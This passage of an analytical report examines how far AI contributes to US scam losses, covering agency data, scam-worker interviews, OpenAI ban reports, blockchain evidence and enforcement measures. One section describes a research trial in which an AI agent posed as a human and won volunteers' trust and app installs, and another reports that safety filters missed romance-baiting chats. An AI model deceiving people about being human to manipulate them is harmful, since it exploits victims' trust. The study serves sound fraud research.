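The three agencies' data are hard to combine. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has no separate field for the amount lost. The FBI passes many of its complaints to the FTC's database, but not those that name a business as the victim. The agencies also have no common definition of a scam, and the choice of definition can change the totals greatly. At the auditors' request, the FBI estimated that about 589,000 of its 2023 complaints concerned scams, with losses of $10.55 billion. For 2025 it counts about 453,000 complaints of "cyber-enabled fraud", with losses of $17.7 billion. Scams almost certainly didn't become rarer while losses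 grew that much, so the two categories probably cover different crimes.

The Government Accountability Office made 16 recommendations. It asked each of the three agencies to do four things about their data:

- look for ways to collect it more consistently
- publish an estimate of the scam complaints they receive
- work together on a national estimate that includes unreported scams
- agree on a definition of a scam

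The FBI accepted the first two recommendations and rejected the others. In its latest response, which Bagdoyan described to Congress in March 2026, the FBI said that producing its own estimates would divert resources from law enforcement, and that agencies such as the FTC were better placed to lead the work. These objections only partly address the recommendation that the agencies make one estimate together.

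The FBI's objection to a common definition is stronger, because the FBI can't force other agencies to adopt one and they work under different laws. The auditors suggested starting from the Federal Reserve's definition, "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain", but the FTC said this didn't match its legal responsibilities. The FBI did offer to explore a shared list of scam types, which might do much of what a common definition would. As of March 2026, none of the agencies had said when it would start the changes it had described.

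A bill described in Congress Docket's *National Strategy for Combating Scams* would require a definition for the three agencies to use and a plan for more consistent data. Its provision on a national estimate is weaker, because an analysis of the obstacles could take the place of a plan to produce the estimate.

None of the 16 recommendations concerns AI, so agencies that adopted them all would have a much better count of scams but would know no more about how many involved AI.

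### What a better measure would need

The simplest improvement would be to split the label. Analysts could record separately whether the scammers advertised an AI product and whether the complainant thinks they used AI as a tool. In the second case, analysts could also record whether the AI supposedly produced text, images, a voice or video, and what evidence the complainant provided, because a saved deepfake is much better evidence than a complainant's suspicion.

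The complaint form could also ask about AI. Since victims often chose the wrong crime type, the questions should be about what they saw or heard. "Did the scammer say that AI would choose your investments?" is easier to answer correctly than "Did the scammer use AI?" Any new question would prompt more people to mention AI, so the FBI would have to treat that year as a new baseline.

Neither change would reveal AI use that victims didn't notice. To detect it, investigators would need to examine a random sample of complaints without the label. If they checked 1,000 investment complaints and found AI in 250, the true share would probably be between 22% and 28%. To estimate losses, they would need to sample extra complaints from people who lost large sums, because those complaints account for so much of the money lost.

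Deciding which of the 1,000 cases involved AI would be the difficult part. Investigators can examine a saved video or recording, but they usually can't tell from a chat log whether a person or an LLM wrote the messages. Seized phones, payments for AI software and interviews with former workers would be more reliable evidence. That evidence is available only for operations that investigators have reached, which may not be typical.

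Without new research, the FBI could produce all its tables from the same version of the data, state how many complaints have no crime type, and correct the figures for Oregon.

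## How scam operations use AI, and whether it brings in more money

Former scam workers know about uses of AI that victims never notice and the FBI's label can't capture. Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most (115) were low-level scammers, mainly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said ChatGPT was part of daily work.

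It is much harder to establish whether AI brings in more money. The experiments so far put no real money at risk, and the operations that buy the most AI tools may already have been the most profitable.

### What workers use AI for

Workers mostly used AI for language. They had ChatGPT polish rough drafts, translate messages and draft replies based on the conversation so far. At least three quarters of the 34 workers also described AI-made images, voices or video, including face-swapping in short video calls meant to prove the scammer was real.

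Fewer than 35% mentioned attempts at automation. Some operations used AI to vary their opening messages, and a few were testing whether one worker could use it to keep up conversations with several victims at once. This would probably increase takings more than better grammar would, because a worker's time limits how many victims they can court.

The researchers found the 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and some may have worked in the same compounds, so the interviews can't reliably show what share of scam workers use ChatGPT. If the sample had been random, the true share would very likely be above 90%. The interviews still leave little doubt that AI had become a routine tool in this kind of fraud. They provide no evidence about the Ponzi schemes and stock frauds that the FBI also counts as investment fraud.

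### How much of the work people still do

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87%, or about 260, made first contact with victims and won their trust. The other 13% managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. The paper's abstract presents the 87% as a share of all scam labor, but it comes from this one division. Because the conversations are scripted and conducted in text, the 87% is also an estimate of how much of the work AI might take over. It does not measure how much AI had already taken over.

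No interviewee described AI running the whole trust-building stage, let alone a complete scam. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than AI for the same work. Senior staff also handled the final stage themselves, because it required improvising when a victim hesitated and a mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

Blockchain records also suggest that the fraud still depends on people. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, finds that payments to crypto investment scams drop noticeably during the week of Chinese New Year. Meta saw a similar dip in scams during China's October holiday.

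The researchers expect full automation eventually, as AI gets cheaper and police raids make compounds riskier to run. Their interviews ended in 2025, so the cost comparison may already have changed.

### What OpenAI and international agencies have found

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described several scam networks that it banned. One, very likely based in Cambodia, ran social media ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men who clicked. Workers using ChatGPT, with some automated help, then continued the conversation on a messaging app. Later, a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim in a final demand, which they called the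 "kill".

OpenAI calls this mix of staff and chatbot unusual. It thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' own messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day. The sums per victim seem to have been far smaller than in crypto investment fraud. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, although OpenAI converts it to $12,000.

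Another Cambodian network invented law firms that offered to recover victims' losses, a scam the FBI had warned about in August 2025. It also linked to a fake IC3 website. The scammers used AI to make fake bar association cards, but they most often asked it to translate.

*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a third network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet. Its members used dating profiles to lead people into fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold, and made images of trading screens and forged passports. Such images probably save scammers little money, since one trafficking survivor told Gressel's team that a copy of a whole trading website cost just over $200. The network also used ChatGPT for administration, including records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. AI can therefore make captive workers easier to manage, which could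 delay their replacement.

These cases are consistent with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which reports that the groups the company banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working, not designing new ones around it.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI-generated content alone "does not appear to have been the decisive factor" in how well the operations it studied performed. Its best evidence comes from political influence campaigns, in which some posts from a single batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. For scams, it offers only the Indonesian case, where targeted ads seem to have drawn most of the response. That reading is sensible, but OpenAI had no similar operation without AI to compare it with. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own products, and it has a commercial reason to play down AI's role in crime.

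Interpol officials consider AI more important. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), they say scam centers use inexpensive AI tools to reach more potential victims quickly. They add that the job ads luring people to the centers used to be easy to spot because they were poorly made. The Poipet network made such ads with AI, so the technology may help operators find workers as well as victims.

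The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published a new assessment in July 2026. It documents criminals' use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. McPherson, writing for Reuters, reports that the agency estimates scam losses in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. (JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) gives the lower figure as $8.3 billion, apparently by dropping a digit.)

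The agency's estimate for 2023 was lower, at $18 billion to $37 billion (UNODC, 2024), but it covered only East and Southeast Asia. The methods may differ too, so the gap between the estimates can't be treated as growth in fraud, much less as the effect of AI. The same page reports an increase of more than 600% in mentions of deepfake content aimed at criminal groups on the platforms UNODC monitored. Those mentions measure how much people advertised or discussed the tools, and they could increase sevenfold even if few scammers used them.

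### Can AI win more trust than a person?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could build trust on its own. Each of 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform a scammer would ask a victim to install.

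The volunteers trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007, so a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on perceived reliability, but that difference could have been chance (p = 0.076). The AI partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners.

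Those percentages represent ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human partner's. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* calls the difference significant but gives no p-value. A standard test for paired results would give p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. If even one of them didn't, the p-value would be at least 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The trust scores are therefore stronger evidence than the installations, although installing an app is closer to what scammers want.

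The human partners were also weak competition for the AI. They came from a university, had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular jobs. The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI partner, which was built to restart conversations that had gone quiet. The AI may have done better mainly because it was more available, and a scam worker on a long shift with a quota would also be more available than these human partners were. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better than the human partners did.

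The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI partner recommended a productivity app that it said it had been helping a friend improve, a story it had introduced two days earlier. Some volunteers may have installed the productivity app as a favor. Both apps were free, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending someone $50,000.

Other features of the trial could make it understate the danger. The volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than most victims, and much more capable models have since replaced the two it used.

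But the trial compared an AI agent with a person working alone, whereas the interviews describe people who work with AI and then pass the victim to a manager. The most relevant comparison for current losses would be between workers who have ChatGPT and workers who don't, because it would let researchers estimate what AI adds to that arrangement.

Later work has tended to drop these qualifications. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the trial as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and getting people to comply. The trial compared AI only with hastily trained university recruits, and it tested compliance only with a request involving a free app.

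Several volunteers briefly suspected that their AI partner wasn't human, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion or accepted a simple excuse. When told that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. This is relevant to the FBI's "AI Related" label because victims may likewise miss AI during a scam and become confident about it after someone suggests it, whether or not the suggestion is right.

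### A larger trial with pretend money

A Canadian trial had many more participants and came closer to measuring whether AI brings in more money. In the trial, reported in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, participants divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investments promoted on a simulated social media feed. Three were genuine and three were scams. Some participants saw conventional scam posts, and others saw versions that the researchers had enhanced with widely available AI tools. Those who saw the AI-enhanced versions put 22% more money into the scams.

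The trial in the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI and Retail Investing Scams and Countermeasures* (2024) divided 2,010 participants among four groups. Two of the groups also received some protection against scams, so the 22% comes from comparing the other two, which had perhaps 500 people each.

A browser warning cut the share of money going to scams by 17 percentage points, or 31%, which implies that people without the warning put roughly 55% of their money into the AI-enhanced scams, and therefore roughly 45% into the conventional ones. Someone who divided the money equally among the six posts would have put 50% into scams. The participants were thus poor at spotting scams of either kind, doing slightly better than chance with conventional scams and slightly worse with AI-enhanced ones.

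This trial is the best available evidence that AI makes a fraudulent investment more attractive, but it covers only the advertisement. Participants had to look at the posts and had no money of their own at stake. They also made a single decision, while a victim of crypto investment fraud spends weeks talking to a scammer. The trial is from 2024, so a repeat with current tools might find a larger effect, or a smaller one if people have since become suspicious of polished ads.

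### Average losses in the FBI's figures

If AI makes scams more persuasive, victims might lose more money each. The FBI doesn't publish average losses for investment fraud, but they follow from its counts and totals:

| Investment complaints | Average loss, 2024 | Average loss, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $137,100 | $118,500 | −14% |
| People aged 60 and over | $194,100 | $207,900 | +7% |
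| Everyone else, including people who gave no age | $123,100 | $91,500 | −26% |
| AI-tagged | no count | $145,100 | – |
| Not AI-tagged | no count | $116,800 | – |

The average loss was 24% higher in AI-tagged complaints than in the rest. AI may make scams more effective, but there are other possible explanations. People who lost more may think harder about how the scam worked and write more in their complaints, which could make an AI tag more likely. Scammers who advertise a nonexistent AI trading system may also attract people with more to invest. A few very large losses could also produce the whole gap, since it amounts to $123 million across the 4,356 AI-tagged complaints, and twelve complaints of about $10 million each would be enough to account for it.

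The comparison could also hide a real effect. If scammers also used AI in most of the untagged cases, both groups would be mostly AI-assisted fraud, and the difference between them would be a poor measure of what AI adds.

Scammers who reach more people can take more in total while taking less from each, so the 14% fall in the overall average loss isn't evidence against AI bringing in more money.

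The fall in the average came entirely from people under 60 and people who gave no age. Older people made up a larger share of complainants in 2025, which on its own would have raised the overall average. But the age groups aren't fully comparable between years, because more people gave their age in 2025. The average could rise or fall whether or not AI was making scammers more money.

### What blockchain payments show

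Scammers who buy AI tools with cryptocurrency leave a record of the purchase. Chainalysis used such records to compare scams that had visible links to Chinese sellers of AI tools with scams that had none. Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, gave the results to a Senate committee in January 2026:

| | Linked to AI sellers | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
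| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven concludes that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and probably makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the same operation "reaching more people and converting more of them". The number of transfers is consistent with more victims, but the data don't measure persuasion, because a blockchain doesn't record people who refused to pay. Daily revenue and daily transfers differ between the two groups by about the same factor, so the typical payment was probably similar in size in both.

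Chainalysis also did not track the same operation with and without AI. A large scam operation has more money to spend on AI tools and more wallets in which investigators might find a payment to a seller. The operations that bought the tools would therefore probably be larger than the ones that didn't, even if the tools were useless.

Two other figures in the testimony suggest that this is a serious problem. Burns Koven says that scams using phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake websites, are "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. For scams that use social media accounts bought in bulk, the figure is 238. A kit could not plausibly multiply one gang's takings by 688, so most of that difference must come from the kind of operation that buys kits. The same is probably true of much of the 4.5-fold difference for AI.

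The comparison group probably also includes scams that use AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see. If nearly all operations use a general chatbot, as Gressel's interviews suggest, Chainalysis was comparing scams that bought specialist tools with scams that didn't. That could make AI's total effect look smaller than it is, even if other errors make it look larger.

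Chainalysis could produce better evidence from its existing records. It could measure how each operation's takings changed after its first payment to an AI seller, then compare that with the change at similar operations that hadn't yet bought from one. This would avoid comparing large gangs with small ones, though an operation might still buy AI tools just as it was expanding for other reasons.

The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells blockchain data and investigation software to governments and businesses, and Burns Koven's testimony recommends wider use of technology to prevent and investigate scams. The same caution applies to TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm. The Next Web cites it for a rise of nearly 500% in "AI-enabled scam activity" over a year. That figure doesn't measure how much money the scams brought in, and a new practice can still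 be rare after growing by 500%.

Chainalysis also found that the average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to a version of its report republished by Asia Times. The average loss per cryptocurrency complaint to IC3 rose by only about 1% over the same period. Victims may have made fewer but larger payments, or Chainalysis may have identified a different mix of scams. Chainalysis counts payments worldwide, while IC3 counts complaints, mostly from Americans.

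The company's yearly totals fit less well with the idea that AI has transformed the business. Burns Koven says scammers received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, and estimates a record $17 billion for 2025. That is at most 42% more than in any earlier year of that period. By contrast, the FBI's figures for losses to crypto investment fraud grew eightfold between 2021 and 2025.

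Part of the gap may arise because Chainalysis keeps finding more scam wallets and revising its totals upward. Americans may also have become more likely to report their losses. But the gap could be partly real if scammers shifted from victims elsewhere to Americans, which better translation would make easier. AI could then add a lot to American losses but much less to the industry's worldwide income.

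### How much of the losses could be due to AI?

If AI increases a scammer's takings by 20%, it doesn't account for 20% of the money. A scammer who would have taken $100,000 without AI now takes $120,000. The extra $20,000 is a sixth of the new total. More generally, if AI raises takings by a fraction r:

losses due to AI = total losses × share of losses involving AI × r ÷ (1 + r)

Suppose scammers used AI in 90% of the $8.65 billion in investment losses reported for 2025, and it raised their takings in those cases by 20%. About $1.3 billion would then be due to AI ($8.65 billion × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2). If AI doubled their takings, the figure would be about $3.9 billion. The table adds a lower share and the ratio from Chainalysis:

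| Effect of AI on takings | Due to AI if used in 50% of losses | Due to AI if used in 90% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| None (it only saves on wages) | $0 | $0 |
| 20% more | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Twice as much | $2.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 4.5 times as much | $3.4 billion | $6.1 billion |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe. If it were right, investment losses without AI would have fallen from the $3.3 billion reported for 2022, when hardly any scammers could have been using ChatGPT, to $2.6 billion in 2025. If AI doubled takings in 90% of cases, 2025 losses without it would have been about $4.8 billion, close to the 2023 total. That is possible, but it would mean that almost nothing else had made the fraud grow since 2023.

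An effect nearer to 20% seems more likely, because most of the uses insiders describe are translation and editing, which scammers could already do with older software or by recruiting people who spoke the right languages. The Ontario trial's result of 22% is close to the assumed 20%, but this is partly luck because the trial covered only the ads.

Gains at different stages would multiply. If AI brought in 20% more people through better ads, and 20% more of those people came to trust the scammer, the number ready to invest would rise by 44%. But the senior staff who take the victims' money can handle only so many cases at once. To get the full benefit, operators would have to train more of these staff or trust software with the final stage.

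Even a modest effect could make AI matter more than the FBI's label suggests. If scammers used AI in the scams behind 90% of losses, and it raised their takings from those scams by 9%, it would be responsible for about $640 million, roughly the AI-tagged total. The match would be a coincidence, because the calculation counts only the extra money that AI brought in.

The calculation also counts every extra dollar that one scammer takes as a new loss. But some victims would otherwise have lost the same savings to a different scammer, so AI did not increase the amount stolen from them.

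It also leaves out losses that AI prevented. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That comparison counts uses rather than dollars, and it comes from the company that sells ChatGPT. One scammer's request can also help deceive many people, while a worried user is usually checking a single message.

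## Which measures have reduced the losses

Measures that interrupt payments have the best evidence of savings, and they work whether or not the scammers used AI. In 2025 the FBI estimated that one program had saved victims $226 million, while another froze $679 million in stolen transfers. Some people benefited from both, so together they saved or froze at most $905 million, compared with reported losses of $20.9 billion.

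People who think AI drives the losses would favor controls on AI tools. Those who blame organized crime, crypto payments and platforms want more arrests, faster freezes on stolen funds, and legal duties for the companies that scammers use. US agencies have mostly worked on arrests and payments, so much less evidence exists on remedies aimed at AI.

### Warning victims during the scam

Operation Level Up, which the FBI started with the Secret Service in January 2024, looks for people who are still paying into a fake crypto investment. An FBI official told TribLive that agents start with wallets that receive stolen money, trace the payments back through the public ledger to the people making them, with help from exchanges, and then phone those people. AI can make a scammer more convincing, but it doesn't hide the payments.

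Most of the 3,780 people the operation notified in 2025 did not know they were paying a scammer. The FBI says the operation stopped one person from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and another from selling her house to invest $500,000. Agents also referred 38 people for suicide intervention, a benefit the savings estimate does not measure.

The savings estimate is hard to check. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*, from April 2026, describes the savings as money that victims "otherwise would have sent" to the scammers, but does not explain how agents calculate the amount. The estimated savings of $225.9 million for 2025 come to about $60,000 per person notified, roughly half the average loss in a crypto investment complaint.

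That seems plausible. A victim who is about to sell a house gives agents a definite figure, but nobody can know when other victims would have run out of money or become suspicious. The estimate would be too high if some victims didn't believe the agent and kept paying, or later lost the same savings to another scammer.

Even if the estimate is right, the savings equal only about 3% of the $7.2 billion that people reported losing to crypto investment fraud that year. The operation reached one person for every 16 who filed a complaint about this type of fraud. Expanding it would take many more trained agents, because on each call an agent has to persuade someone that a trusted friend is stealing from them.

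The totals since January 2024 suggest that the operation hasn't been speeding up:

| Date | Victims notified | Estimated savings | Savings per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4,300 | $285 million | $66,000 |
| June 2025 | 6,475 | $401 million | $62,000 |
| March 2026 | 8,935 | $563 million | $63,000 |
| November 2026 | 11,000 | $690 million | $63,000 |

The June 2025 figures come from the law firm Orrick (2025). The last row is less certain because FBI Director Kash Patel credits its results to Operation Blackout, the FBI's campaign against scam centers (Justice Department, 2026). But the savings per victim are so close to Level Up's that Patel was almost certainly giving Level Up's total since 2024. If so, the FBI warned about 260 people a month after March 2026, compared with 315 a month in 2025.

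### Freezing stolen transfers

IC3's recovery team uses a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain to freeze stolen money. When a victim reports a transfer quickly enough, the team asks the receiving bank to hold whatever is left. If the thief has already moved the money to a second account, the team can ask the bank holding that account to do the same. For international transfers, the team works with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and FBI offices abroad.

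In 2025 the team froze $507 million in 3,574 domestic cases and $172 million in 326 international ones. It froze about half of the $65.4 million that victims aged 60 and over reported losing.

Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million for a property to an account named in a fraudulent email, and the team got the account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which already knew about the fraud, contacted the sending bank, which recalled the money.

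Usually no company can freeze stolen cryptocurrency until it reaches an exchange. Some coins have an issuer that can freeze them, but it has to act before the scammers swap them for another asset. The Kill Chain's results therefore support the view that the payment method affects whether stolen money can be recovered.

### Pursuing the organizers

Federal prosecutors in Washington, DC, launched the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Justice Department's Criminal Division. IRS Criminal Investigation has since joined. By the launch, the team had seized and forfeited $401.7 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud*.

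By April 2026 the Strike Force had restrained $702 million, so the holders couldn't move it. The total reached $1.08 billion by November 24, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force* page. That is an increase of about $54 million a month, or 9% of the $600 million a month that people reported losing to crypto investment fraud in 2025. In February 2025 an FBI official called the amounts frozen and seized "very, very small" compared with the losses, so this is probably an improvement. But victims get nothing until the government completes forfeiture and approves their claims, and some of the coins may have come from victims in other countries.

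Arrests are meant to stop the fraud itself. The Shunda compound in Myanmar operated from at least January 2025 until an armed group, the Karen National Liberation Army, seized it that November. Prosecutors allege that a worker there took more than $3 million from one American, and that people there celebrated the theft as a model for others. They have charged two of the compound's managers, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie, who allegedly moved to a compound in Cambodia after the seizure and tried to continue the fraud. Thai police arrested both in early 2026.

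The case shows that the loss of a compound may achieve little if its managers go free. It could also produce better evidence about the use of AI. FBI agents reviewed thousands of phones and hard drives from Shunda and interviewed dozens of former workers. Patel says Operation Blackout has taken more than 14,000 devices in all. The FBI could publish how many of them contained AI tools.

Other operations have targeted several scam centers at once. In April 2026, police in Dubai, working with the FBI and Chinese authorities, arrested 275 people and helped dismantle at least nine centers, and Thai police arrested one other person, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). In September, the Strike Force acted against Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run marketplace for scammers, and restrained $52 million in a day, according to the Justice Department's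 *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). Closing a marketplace could disrupt many compounds that depend on it, at least until the sellers find another.

Arrests alone haven't reversed the growth of another type of fraud, which is run from call centers. In 2025 the FBI helped Indian police make about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations against these centers, which specialize in fake technical support and government impersonation. Reported losses to those two frauds still rose by more than half that year, to $2.9 billion. Losses might have risen further without the arrests, and some of the benefit may come later.

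### The Prince Group's bitcoin

The largest seizure shows how difficult it can be to return stolen money. In October 2025, prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They also sought forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin, the largest forfeiture action ever, according to the Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*.

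The value of the 127,271 seized bitcoin had fallen to about $9 billion by March 2026, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*. That was still more than the crypto investment losses people reported to IC3 for 2025. But the Justice Department had quickly rejected many claims from people who said they were victims, partly because the claimants couldn't link their losses to those coins.

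Many victims would be unable to prove that link. The coins did not move from late 2020 until mid-2024, when they were transferred to other wallets, and they have stayed there since. Someone who lost money in 2025 therefore can't trace it to those coins, even if Prince Group ran the scam. Lawyers for alleged victims want a special fund instead, which could pay people without requiring each of them to trace their money through the blockchain.

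In one forfeiture case, government lawyers argued that victims shouldn't recover money they had sent to scammers, because the transfers "were made voluntarily". But the IRS can treat the same kind of payment as a theft when a victim claims a tax deduction.

ICIJ also found problems with the evidence against Chen. The indictment uses a photo of a man bound to an overturned chair as an example of Prince Group's violence, but the same photo had appeared in 2020 on a Mongolian-language website, in a post about an unrelated medical incident. A Prince Group spokesperson called the indictment "air cover for a giant cash grab". Using the photo was an embarrassing mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the company ran scam compounds.

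Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, which makes a trial in the United States unlikely. In March, his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the forfeiture case and make the government explain how it got the bitcoin. Prosecutors replied that Chen had no standing to object, according to Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*. The case was still at an early stage in June, when the government asked the judge to order Chen and Prince Group to answer written questions (MLex, *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond*, 2026).

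### Results since the 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, on cybercrime and fraud, on March 6, 2026. It may help return money to victims, because it directs the attorney general to recommend whether to set up a program that would pay seized funds directly to them. It also directs the secretary of state to press foreign governments to act against scam centers. Countries that tolerate the centers could face sanctions, visa restrictions or cuts in aid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Combats Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes* (2026).

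In November the Justice Department reported that prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases against more than 800 defendants since the order. The count includes extraditions, guilty verdicts and sentences, and many of those cases must have begun before the order. NewsRadio WIOD's *DOJ Details Scam Crackdown* (2026) incorrectly describes all 800 defendants as newly charged.

The same caution applies to the "nearly $17 billion" that Patel says Operation Blackout has seized. The Prince Group bitcoin at its October 2025 value, plus everything the Strike Force has restrained, comes to about $16.1 billion. Most of the $17 billion is therefore probably bitcoin that the government held before the order, valued at an old price. NewsRadio WIOD puts the amount recovered at $8 billion, perhaps because it uses a more recent price.

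NewsRadio WIOD also reports Patel's count of 29 compounds dismantled and 2,200 trafficking victims freed. The freed victims are less than 1% of the industry's estimated 300,000 workers. The FBI won't have full-year loss figures for 2026 until the year ends, and even those may not show whether the crackdown worked, because people often report a fraud months after it began.

### Legal duties for platforms

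Under a bill in Congress called the SCAM Act (short for Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct), online platforms would need to take "reasonable steps" against fraudulent ads, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one of its sponsors. Platforms would have to check who is buying ads. They would have 72 hours to review a flagged ad and another 24 hours to remove a confirmed scam, according to Modern Action, a site that summarizes bills.

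Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects US platforms from liability for what other people post. The bill would remove that protection when a platform violates the bill's rules. But a platform that followed and funded an FTC-approved fraud detection program would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable steps, as PolicyRisk explains.

PYMNTS reports that the American Bankers Association and AARP support the effort. Banks may prefer duties on platforms because the alternative could be rules that make banks compensate more victims.

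The SCAM Act is not law. Gallego and Senator Bernie Moreno introduced it on February 4, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House version was still in committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Stricter checks could also block honest advertisers, especially small businesses with little paperwork. Criminals may pass the same checks with forged documents, which AI makes easier to produce. The presumption in favor of approved programs could also protect a platform whose program catches few scams in practice.

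The bill's deadlines are also fairly generous. More than 20,000 people saw the Reuters test ads in a week. If someone had flagged those ads on the first day and the platform had taken the full 96 hours, more than 11,000 people could still have seen them. The bill also covers only commercial ads, so it wouldn't stop a WhatsApp message like the one Kyle Holder received.

Pressure on platforms could reduce losses substantially, because Meta's enforcement team roughly halved the share of the company's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads.

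Lawsuits could create similar pressure without a new law. As of July 2026, three lawsuits sought to hold Meta liable for scam ads. The plaintiffs were the Consumer Federation of America, which sued in Washington, DC; Santa Clara County, which sued in California; and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, who sued in 2025. Meta says it already removes scam ads on a large scale, and it will probably also rely on Section 230.

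Companies can also act voluntarily. In May 2026 the Strike Force shared information with Meta, Google, Microsoft, Coinbase and others during a "Disruption Week". The companies disrupted criminal activity on more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). They froze $3.8 million in cryptocurrency, less than people reported losing to crypto investment fraud in an average five-hour period in 2025. Scammers can also open new accounts, so the disruption may have slowed them only briefly.

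### Limits on crypto kiosks

A daily limit on cryptocurrency kiosk payments gives victims time to reconsider, or a relative time to notice. California has limited each customer to $1,000 a day since January 2024, and several other states have since set limits. The average kiosk complaint to IC3 in 2025 involved about $28,900, which would take 29 days to pay under California's limit.

A limit on kiosk transactions would help most with frauds that depend on panic, such as fake technical support, and much less with crypto investment fraud, in which the scammer is willing to wait. Kiosks accounted for only about 3% of all cryptocurrency losses in 2025, and in 2024 less than 1% of crypto investment losses went through them. Scammers can also get around the limit by sending victims to machines run by different companies or persuading them to open an account at an exchange. The limit also restricts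 lawful customers.

### What AI developers can do

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America puts more emphasis on AI. In testimony to the Senate's aging committee, Winters (2026) wrote that losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dates to the end of 2023. Investment losses were growing quickly long before then, but he could still be right that AI developers should do more.

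AI developers can ban scammers' accounts, as OpenAI did with the networks in Cambodia. A ban interrupts the scammers' work, and the company's records can help investigators see how an operation is organized. But a banned scammer can switch to another company's chatbot or download a free model and run it privately. No published figures show that bans have reduced victims' losses.

Developers also have trouble recognizing this kind of fraud because, for weeks, the conversation is mostly about work, family and how someone slept. When Gressel and colleagues tested popular safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, the filters detected none of them.

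Chatbots can also help people check a suspected scam, but only if they are suspicious enough to ask, and most of the people Level Up phoned were not. Warnings that appear automatically, like the browser warning in the Canadian trial, may work better.

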